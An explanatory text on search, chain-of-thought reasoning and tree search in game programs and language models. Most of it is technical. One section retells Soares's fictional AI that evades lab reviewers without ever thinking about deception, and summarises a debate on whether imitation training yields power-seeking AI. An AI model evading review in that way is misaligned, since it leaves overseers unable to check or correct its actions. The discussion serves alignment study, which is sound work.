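Matching accuracy only considers the program's first choice. Jacob and colleagues also computed the cross-entropy, which is lower when the program gives more probability to the move the human played. For Maia1900 it falls from 1.440 without search to 1.418 at $c=2$, but is back at 1.443 at $c=1$ and rises to 1.529 at $c=0.5$. The Go network shows the same pattern. Of the two settings that win over 90% of games, then, $c=1$ is about level with the raw networks on this stricter measure of human likeness, and $c=0.5$ is clearly worse. The researchers calculated the cross-entropy from the smooth formula that the search's visit counts approximate, because the search sometimes gave no visits to the human's move, which would make the cross-entropy infinite.

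Which values of $c$ work well also depends on the number of playouts. The penalty for deviating from the proposer shrinks roughly as $c/\sqrt{N}$, so raising the playouts from 50 to 800 while keeping $c=2$ reduces it as much as lowering $c$ to 0.5. A developer who tunes a search to be human-like therefore has to tune it again after increasing the number of playouts. And 50 playouts are far too few for the search to visit a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, so nothing like move 37 could have happened in these experiments.

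The starting value given to untried moves also affects how soon a search tries unlikely ones. If untried moves start at zero, a bad position makes the search turn to unlikely moves early. Jacob and colleagues avoided this by giving each untried move the average value of the moves already tried. They note that major programs set this value differently and that publications have often left it out.

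AlphaZero learned from self-play both to propose moves and to evaluate positions. Its play is superhuman but often hard for people to understand, even when they can query its analysis. Jacob and colleagues tested networks from KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, which also learns by self-play. These networks matched professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, at least 14 points below the human-trained Go network. The largest drop caused by search in any row of the table is under 4 points. Over this range, changing what the networks learned from affected the match rate much more than changing the search.

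### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command units on a map of Europe. Jacob and colleagues used the variant without messages. Their algorithm for it, piKL-Hedge, replaces ordinary tree search, which doesn't work when everyone moves at once. It looks one turn ahead:

1. A network that imitates humans lists up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The algorithm plays the turn over and over, drawing one set of orders for each player. A value network trained on human games scores each result.
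3. After each round, every player shifts probability towards orders that would have scored better, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the human-imitating network.
4. The program plays according to the average of these probabilities over all rounds.

The program only imitates when $\lambda$ is very large and ignores the penalty when $\lambda=0$. At $\lambda=0.1$ it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At $\lambda=0.001$ it scored about 5% higher than the searches without a penalty and predicted humans about 6% better. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

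The searches without a penalty chose from the same short lists of human-like orders and used the same human-trained evaluator, yet they predicted people's choices much worse than imitation did. A human-like proposer and a human-trained evaluator therefore don't guarantee human-like choices, because a selection rule that only pursues the score can still pick the less typical orders on the list.

A theorem shows that, after many rounds, piKL-Hedge's divergence from the imitator is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, that is 10 nats, about as much as best-of-60,000 allows. The theorem permits much larger departures from human play than the program makes, so the program's closeness to human play is an experimental finding. Jacob and colleagues report that the direction of the KL penalty made little difference in their uses.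 That fits Diplomacy, where the list leaves out the very rare actions for which direction matters most.

### Allie and its successors

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which learned from 91 million Lichess games to predict a person's next move, how long they would think about it, and who would win. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts that a human would think longer, averaging 50 playouts. Several versions played 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

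Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search, at 2318 with a constant 50 playouts, and at 2528 with adaptive search. A player rated almost 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 90% in a match. Yet both kinds of search raised move-matching accuracy, averaged over players of all strengths, only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Most of that improvement was among players rated 2300 and above. A few critical moves can decide a game, so a program's results can change greatly while it matches human moves about as often as before. A high share of human-like steps is therefore weak evidence about the outcomes of a system that acts in the world.

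Models can also get better at predicting human moves without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions with no search and less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Such networks may do some planning internally. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when set to a higher rating, and compared this to the way human players plan further ahead as they improve. The finding is only suggestive, because deeper layers could be doing something other than looking ahead. But learning to plan would help a network predict people who plan, so a pure predictor may do some search internally even when no search has been added to it.

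Maia-3 predicts moves less accurately for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, scored them with the superhuman engine Stockfish, and trained a small network on human games to rerank them. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2800, the scores hardly helped. Stockfish evaluates moves very differently from a human, but its scores helped predict human moves because the network had learned from human games how much weight to give them.

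The result for elite players may partly reflect engine use. Known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up at least three quarters of the data above a rating of 3000 before Carlson removed them. Any undetected engine users who remain would make Stockfish's scores look like good predictors of human moves. The evidence about the candidate list seems more reliable. Between ratings of 2500 and 2800, the player's move was among Maia-3's top 16 in 99.9% of decisions. In chess, a developer can therefore restrict a search to human-like moves and still include almost every move people play.

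### From board games to language models

Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and Go about 250. A language model picks each token from tens of thousands, and a plan may take thousands of tokens, so nobody can list all the plans and check that the human ones are among the first 16. The program has to sample plans instead, which makes very rare plans harder to reach than rare moves. It is also much harder to measure what a human would do, because no two people write the same plan word for word.

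Game programs also benefit from exact rules. A chess program can compute the position that follows each move, so looking further ahead introduces no errors about what the board will look like. A program that searches over business plans has to predict how customers and competitors will react, or try the plan and find out. A finished game also has an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo could use true results both to train its value network and to score its simulated games, whereas the evaluator for an essay or a business plan usually scores something that only resembles what the developer wants.

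These differences suggest that search over text will be weaker than search in games. The game results are also too reassuring, because chess players want to win and every legal move is acceptable. When a little search made Maia more human, it was pursuing the same goal as the people Maia imitated. Most restaurant owners who don't file false complaints about competitors could easily have thought of doing so, so searching harder for ways to raise their rankings gets no closer to what they would choose. Chess and Go can test whether steps and plans stay human, but they can test almost nothing about scruples. Diplomacy is a better test of those, because a player rarely wins without help from others. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that imitated human Diplomacy players was trained further by reinforcement learning, and its cooperation with other players broke down.

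## Long reasoning: chaining typical steps

A language model mostly has to look ahead by writing, whereas a chess program does so by computing positions. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next. Developers first elicited these chains through prompts. They now also use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write long chains by default.

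Writing out steps can change an answer's probability much more than best-of-$N$, which makes an output at most $N$ times more likely, and it needs only one sample and no evaluator. If a model has to give the product of two six-digit numbers immediately, it may assign the right answer almost no probability, and even a thousand samples would probably miss it. Once the model has written out the partial products, the same answer may be nearly certain. The weights are the same, but the model now predicts its answer from text that includes the partial products, so the limit of $N$ doesn't apply.

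### How local predictions combine

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the way facts cluster in text. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the capital's climate. A model trained on both pages is more likely to correctly answer a question about the climate of France's capital if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

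If $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose $B$ is true 90% of the time when $A$ is true and 10% of the time when it isn't, while $C$ is true 90% of the time when $B$ is true and 20% of the time when it isn't. Then $C$ has a probability of 83% if $A$ is true and 27% if $A$ is false. A model that has never seen $A$ and $C$ together tends to predict $C$'s overall probability, which is 55% if $A$ is true half the time. If the model first writes down a value for $B$ and then predicts $C$, its predictions average 83% when $A$ is true and 27% when $A$ is false over many samples.

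Prystawski and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another. Most training examples showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. When the researchers asked about those pairs, the models did better if they generated other variables first. The models selected these variables themselves, and 70% of the time their selections covered every path of influence between the pair. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Generating intermediate variables also made little difference when each example showed nearly all the variables, or when the clusters grouped mostly unrelated variables, which gave the model no reliable links to chain.

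A model can chain facts about actions in the same way. One page may mention that a hygiene complaint brings an inspector, another that inspectors sometimes close a kitchen for an afternoon, and a third that a review site ranks closed restaurants lower. By writing these facts in sequence, a model could arrive at a plan for overtaking a competitor, even though none of the pages contains such a plan. Any reason to prefer that plan has to come from the prompt, an evaluator or training, not from the chain itself.

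### What a chain can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. Without written steps, a transformer does the same few rounds of computation for a hard question as for an easy one. This was one reason Veedrac's fictional developer thought the predictor was safe. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this limit on computation changes with the number of written steps. The table gives their results for an input of $n$ tokens, and its last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

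| Written steps | What a suitable transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a fixed number of highly parallel rounds can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ | Any process that updates one of a fixed set of states with each token it reads |
| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

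In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The tokens it writes record the machine's state and memory, and each pass through the network carries out one more step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also found that a linear number of steps adds a lot to what transformers can solve, while a logarithmic number adds very little. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the class of problems that transformers can solve.

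These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. A polynomial number of steps may also be far too many to run. The theorems still refute the developer's argument, because a network with a short, fixed computation per token could in principle write out an entire tree search, move by move.

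### Errors and backtracking

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the model succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In general the probability is $p^n$ for $n$ steps with accuracy $p$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

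$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, the model completes a 69-step chain about half the time. With 99.9%, it completes a 693-step chain equally often, so an improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps lets the model complete chains ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a later step can correct an earlier one if the model backtracks. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines backtracking as abandoning a line of reasoning before it is complete and returning to an earlier point in the text. How much this helps depends on how often the model notices its errors and how often a retry works. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that when a system that answers questions about images correctly detected an error, its first retry led to a correct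 continuation about 51% of the time.

The table applies that figure to the 100-step task. It assumes that the model notices 80% of its errors, including those in its retries, and never rejects a correct step.

| Treatment of errors | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 37% | 69 |
| One retry for each error noticed | 55% | 117 |
| Unlimited retries | 72% | 210 |
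| Retries that always work | 82% | 346 |

Better retries can't raise success above 82%, because a fifth of the errors go unnoticed. To notice an error, the model has to judge the step, so a chain with backtracking already contains a small search. The same model proposes steps, evaluates them and decides which to keep.

Evidence on how well models do this is mixed. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer backtracks in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning, for every model and benchmark it covers. Hard problems could explain that, since they cause both backtracking and mistakes. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that doesn't write down its intermediate steps. The model switched between settled answers on 32% of questions, and its accuracy on those was 34% higher than on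 the rest. The switches weren't random, since in 72% of them the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the wording of the question.

Real errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, got nearly every first step right, but without written reasoning its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. The more errors the researchers inserted into the record of earlier answers, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. In 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer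 without a chain of thought.

Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue whatever text it is given, so a record full of errors makes further errors likely. This also applies to unusual plans, because each step in a chain is typical only given the steps before it. Once a chain has become unusual, the typical next step may be unusual too.

Code outside the model can also catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take just over a million moves. With one error per thousand moves, a single run would succeed about once in $10^{456}$ attempts. The system instead asked the model for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes. It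 finished without an error. If the votes are independent and there is only one likely wrong answer, a lead of three cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. Voting selects the model's most frequent answer, so it makes each step more typical while allowing plans far longer than any person would carry out.

### The dispute over planning

Carrying out a long plan is different from finding one. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment on reasoning traces comes next, summarise a dispute about whether language models can find plans. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can't, because producing one token after another doesn't support systematic search and backtracking. This conflicts with the results on expressive power if it is a claim about all possible transformers, but whether it holds for trained models has to be tested. Valmeekam and colleagues, who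 tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, are among those who report failures at systematic planning over many steps. Those who think language models can find plans cite reasoning models' strong results in competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games.

Shojaee and colleagues claimed in 2025 that reasoning models offer only an "illusion of thinking", since they fail at Towers of Hanoi once the puzzle has enough disks. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they make a mistake, so they must have had the plan. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a more direct test, which gave models the algorithm and labelled the disks in random order so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. The models still failed on long runs, at a rate consistent with an accumulation of small random errors. *Rethinking the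 Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models write less when the puzzle gets very large, perhaps because the full answer won't fit within the length limit.

These replies cast doubt on whether the failures show an inability to plan. But the successes on Towers of Hanoi don't show an ability to plan, because following a known algorithm isn't planning.

### Does the written search determine the move?

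In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other to study their reasoning. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first with four in a line wins. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14. GPT-5 converted their 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves that each player explicitly considered. For 140 of the traces, a person also drew the tree by hand. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases and typically differed by a single move in the rest.

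The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and the model with the highest average reached only 3.48. Earlier research inferred 4 to 6 plies for humans, but from their moves rather than from anything they wrote. Models that considered more moves won more often. In a regression on breadth (the number of candidate first moves) and depth, only breadth predicted a model's win rate.

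Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree. A *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. A *myopic* rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. When exactly one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The researchers also fitted a mixed rule with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the weight came out near zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, the weight was between 0.21 and 0.44 for three models, on a scale of 0 to 1.

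They also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again from what was left. The table shows how often the move changed. In every row, they also removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing those paragraphs alone changed the move at most 2.1% of the time.

| What else they removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
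| Everything about the most-discussed other move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that look only at first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, but nearly all of the effect comes from its shallowest part. This experiment could understate the value of looking further ahead, because a paragraph that mentions only first moves might contain a verdict that the model reached by doing so, for instance that a move looks strong. Deleting the deeper reasoning but keeping the verdict would then make the deeper reasoning look useless. The comparison of prediction rules avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

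These models did search, but more like best-of-$N$ with a short-sighted evaluator than like AlphaZero. Such an evaluator scores a plan no higher for benefits that appear only after several unremarkable moves. This finding is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one board game and from open models that mostly date from 2025. Nobody outside the companies that make closed models can run the same analysis on them without their full traces. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring deep positions may be sensible for a model that predicts them badly. If so, models that predict them better may start to use them.

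### From ordinary steps to an unusual plan

A chain can also reach an unusual plan without looking far ahead, if each step deals with a problem left by the previous one. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that designs experiments for a laboratory with human staff. The AI's developers have trained it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them.

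1. The AI notices that the laboratory takes much longer to start on long orders than on short ones. The delay comes from people reviewing the orders, but thoughts about reviewers are among those it drops.
2. It treats the delay as an obstacle and looks for what the slow orders have in common.
3. Its thinking keeps breaking off, so it tries a general trick for getting unstuck, which is to restate the problem in abstract form. The problem becomes a network of points and weighted links, with a goal to reach.
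4. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution: send a dozen or so small orders first, then place the long one on a particular weekday.

In the real laboratory, this solution gets the order past the reviewers. The AI's trained aversion to deception didn't stop it, because nothing in the abstract network looked like deception. Soares argues that evading review really would help the AI's project, and that an AI with general problem-solving habits is good at finding facts like that. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of capability, but they can't remove its ability to combine useful habits in new ways without crippling it.

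The fourth step is a search with an explicit goal, so heuristics alone don't produce the plan. But looking for the best option is a common step in human writing, so a chain can be step-anchored throughout and still start an unanchored search.

One reader asked why the AI would turn to an abstract network rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed the question was fair. Another objected that the AI in the story cares only about finishing its project, and said that if it wanted just as strongly to be honest, it would use the same ingenuity to notice how its plans might mislead people. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* likewise proposes training that specifies the model's goals much more strongly, instead of training against deceptive thoughts. Nobody in that discussion claimed to know how to instil such a goal reliably.

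### Would a good imitator learn to pursue power?

In late 2022, Soares debated a related question with Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky's summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, considers a hypothetical training method he chose because it is simple and unusually safe. Developers scale up GPT-3 about a thousandfold, until it has the raw ability to do the work of today's top alignment researchers. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to get it to act exactly as one such researcher, Alice, would. Alice pursues some *instrumental goals*, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources and keeping options open, but she avoids obviously dangerous actions. Both men agree that a completely faithful imitation of her would be safe.

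Soares is about 85% confident that training an AI to do research of this quality would by default make it dangerous. Alice's routine work is easy to predict, since after examining one neuron in a network she examines another. At the frontier of research, her past behaviour no longer determines what she will do next. To predict her there, the AI has to learn what she relies on, such as removing obstacles, building general knowledge and asking what the project is for. Otherwise it works without direction, perhaps examining the first neuron again.

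Soares thinks an AI learns these patterns long before it learns to reliably avoid harm, because they are everywhere in human behaviour and work for almost any goal. Alice's decency is harder to learn from examples, because in most situations a selfish agent would act the same way. Even someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money. In unfamiliar situations, an AI that pursues its goals badly can see that it isn't making progress, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about what is harmful. If Soares is right, imitation can separate step anchoring from norm anchoring without any search around the model.

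Karnofsky thinks this could happen but is much less likely. Avoiding egregiously awful actions is much easier than sharing human values in full, and a realistic amount of training might be enough to achieve it. Pure imitation also removes two pressures that he and Soares agree are dangerous. Developers don't reward the AI for ambitious results beyond what humans can achieve, and they have few chances to accidentally teach it that harm is acceptable if nobody notices.

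He also disagrees about what research requires. He thinks a system could do arbitrarily good alignment research while being dumb in many ways and never reconsidering its own aims, so it might never reach the exotic situations in which Soares expects its restraint to fail. Karnofsky had discussed similar questions with machine-learning researchers who he thought understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was not at all confident he had read them correctly.

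Neither Soares nor Karnofsky could point to decisive evidence. Soares said his confidence came from imagining many training histories and looking for ways the AI could still go wrong, which he suspected was a frustrating answer. Karnofsky allowed that more detailed thought might justify a confidence of 70%. A later reviewer of the post judged that neither side had a conclusive case, but saw a danger in Karnofsky's position. An imitation poor enough never to follow Alice into extreme situations may also be too poor to be useful. Even an accurate imitation of a human may not be safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power.

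Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly current methods produce really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in important ways and showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky said he would change his own mind if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no such alignment research. Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, because he considers much of what others call promising alignment research obviously hopeless.

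## Tree search over written steps and whole solutions

When reasoning models play four-in-a-row, they rarely write out more than two or three moves ahead. A scaffold can make the same model search further without changing its weights.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, describe a general way to do this. They call each step a *thought*. It should be small enough that the model can offer several different ones, but big enough that the model can judge whether each is promising. It might be a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay. The breadth-first version works as follows:

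1. The program asks the model for several possible next thoughts.
2. It asks the same model to score each partial solution that results.
3. It keeps the best few and drops the rest.
4. It goes back to step 1 for each one it kept, until the solutions are complete.

A depth-first version follows the most promising thought as far as it can. If the scorer rates a partial solution as hopeless, the program goes back to the previous point and tries the next thought there.

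### One puzzle by hand

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. A thought is one operation on two of the numbers, which leaves three numbers, then two, then one. The prompt in *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) asks the model for at least six next steps, so suppose the proposer offers these six:

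| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

Yao and colleagues had the model try a few combinations of each set of remaining numbers, then label the set "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A good scorer discards the last three rows. The set 1, 4 and 13 is the easiest of these to mistake for solvable, because 13 − 1 is 12, half of 24. But doubling 12 requires a 2, and only the 4 is left.

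Suppose the program keeps the first three rows. From 4, 4 and 10, the proposer might generate 4 + 4 = 8, 4 × 4 = 16 and 10 − 4 = 6. The first two leave pairs that can't make 24, so the scorer discards them. The third leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The other two rows also lead to 4 and 6, through 13 − 9 = 4 and 9 − 3 = 6 respectively.

A single chain of thought that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 can't succeed unless the model starts again. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

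Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| Tree, keeping one partial solution per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five | 74% |

The jump from 4% to 74% is now dated, because the chains in that experiment consisted of only three equations and an answer, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens and abandon dead ends without any outside program. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* examined reasoning traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found backtracking or self-checking that resembles a tree search written out as one text. Such models presumably score far above 4% on the same puzzles without a tree, but published scores for current ones are hard to find.

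This puzzle doesn't require a language model. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), four numbers allow nearly 13,000 different expressions, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly. Tree search also added little where chain-of-thought prompting already worked, raising GPT-4's score on school maths problems from 86% to 90%.

### Why a tree finds rarer plans than repeated sampling

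The tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle. Yao and colleagues also generated 100 chains per puzzle, about 6,700 tokens in all, and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was right. Even with this scoring, which amounts to giving the chains a perfect evaluator, they solved only 49% of the puzzles. So the tree search solved at least 25 puzzles that all 100 chains missed.

The tree has an advantage because it selects after every step. Best-of-$N$ makes a complete plan at most $N$ times likelier. If a program draws $k$ next steps and keeps one, each step becomes at most $k$ times likelier, so for a plan $\tau$ with $T$ steps

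$$\pi(\tau) \le k^T p(\tau),$$

and the program needs only $kT$ draws of a single step. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the proposer suggests the right next step one time in five. The whole plan then has a probability of about one in ten million. The table assumes that the scorer always recognises the right step.

| Draws per step | Draws in total | Step-by-step search finds the plan | As many complete plans include it |
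|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.9% | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 100 | 32% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 200 | 89% | 0.002% |

The last column even allows ten times as much text, since a complete plan is ten steps long. Every step of this plan is common, so the search is step-anchored, but it returns a plan that the proposer would almost never produce in a single attempt. The advantage disappears if the evaluator can judge only finished plans, because then the program can't tell which partial plans to keep.

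### Imagined worlds, written feedback and real websites

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model predict what each step of a plan would do, which helps in scoring partial plans. They tested this method, RAP, on Blocksworld, a task about stacking blocks in a given order. The model receives the current arrangement and a move, and describes the new arrangement. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to explore different plans. With RAP, LLaMA-33B solved 64% of problems that take two, four or six moves, while chain of thought failed almost completely. However, blocks are easier to predict than people, and an early prediction error can affect every later step in a branch.

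Unusually, RAP's reward for a move includes the move's log-probability under the model, alongside a score for progress towards the goal. In Blocksworld, code lists all the legal moves, so the search can consider one that the model would hardly ever suggest, but the reward penalises that move heavily. A move with a probability of 1 in 10 contributes −2.3, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes −9.2. This penalty doesn't fade with more simulations, as the advantage of likely moves does in AlphaZero's search. Hao and colleagues included it because the model's probabilities are often a good guide, at least near the goal.

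*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduces LATS, which uses one model to propose actions, score the results and write feedback on failed attempts. LATS adds this feedback to the model's input on later attempts. As with a chain of thought, the added text changes what the model suggests next, so a plan that was very unlikely at the start may be quite likely after two failures.

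A program can also try the actions for real. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a search over clicks and typing on simulated websites. A model scores each state 20 times from the instruction, the screenshots and the actions so far, and the program averages the scores. GPT-4o with search and at most five actions per task did substantially better than GPT-4o without search and up to 30 actions. The five-action limit understates the work done with search, because the program also explores alternatives before it settles on each action. Using the website's response instead of a model's prediction removes one source of error, but the program then has to undo actions when it backtracks. Researchers can reset a test site, but some actions on a live site, such as sending a hygiene complaint, can't be undone.

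### Sampling whole solutions and judging them

Scoring partial work is difficult enough that some systems skip it and compare finished solutions. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system of this kind for a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The system works in three stages:

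1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 solutions independently. Some work from text, some from images, and some write code. If the first eight mostly agree, the program stops there.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each receives all the solutions with their reasoning, and names the two most likely to be right.
3. A judge's first choice earns two points and its second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses.

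The system solved 72.9% of the benchmark's semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, which was the highest verified score at the time. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% at $1.90 per task. Land expected stronger models to shrink the gap, and reports that new releases had already begun to do so at a fraction of the cost.

On the public tasks, where full records exist, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right on 144 grids, and the judges missed 17 of these. Compared with guessing the two most common answers, the judges gained a net seven grids. On one of them, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges may also write a new answer. They did so 17 times, which solved one more grid, where all 29 candidates had failed.

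Land tried having the model write hints before solving, and also tried telling it how to reason. Both changes made the candidates more alike and lowered the score on hard puzzles. All these results come from single runs, because each full run cost about $2,400.

### How accurate the scorer must be

Tree search depends more on its scorer than a single round of selection does. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured this on database queries and school maths problems. They compared tree search with *re-ranking*, which is best-of-$N$ with five samples, and with repeated correction of one solution. To control the scorer's accuracy, they gave it the right answers and inverted its scores a fixed share of the time. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the scorer was at most 80% accurate, but it improved sharply at 90% and began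 to beat them.

A likely reason is that tree search gives the scorer's errors more chances to affect the result. When this scorer erred on a wrong maths answer, it gave that answer a perfect score. Among five wrong answers, at least one gets a perfect score 67% of the time at 80% accuracy, and 41% of the time at 90%. Tree search takes this risk at every step, rather than once as re-ranking does, because it gave each step the best score among the complete programs that continued from it.

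Most language models available at the time fell short of 90% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, shown a right and a wrong program, scored the right one higher in about 76% of cases for database queries and 94% for maths. Tree search with language models as scorers took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods and improved results very little. Today's models are better judges, but even GPT-5.2, with two guesses, picked the right grid only 88% of the time when it was among the candidates in Land's system.

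The Game of 24 seems to contradict this, but its steps are easy to score. A few sums are enough to check whether three small numbers can make 24, so even a weak scorer is fairly reliable. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as scorer, the tree search still solved 64% of the puzzles. It solved only 31% when they replaced the proposer instead. Crosswords were harder to score. GPT-4 sometimes abandoned a correct solution because it mistook a rare word such as "agend" for an error, and with this pruning switched off, the search found the solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed. Pruning still helped overall, since the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5% without it, and to 20% without backtracking.

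The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Tree search helps on maths and programming tasks, where a program can check the final answer, and reported gains are routinely 10% to 40% over a single answer. It adds little on open-ended or easy tasks. If the scorer's ratings track correctness poorly, more search can lower accuracy, because it finds wrong answers that the scorer rates highly.

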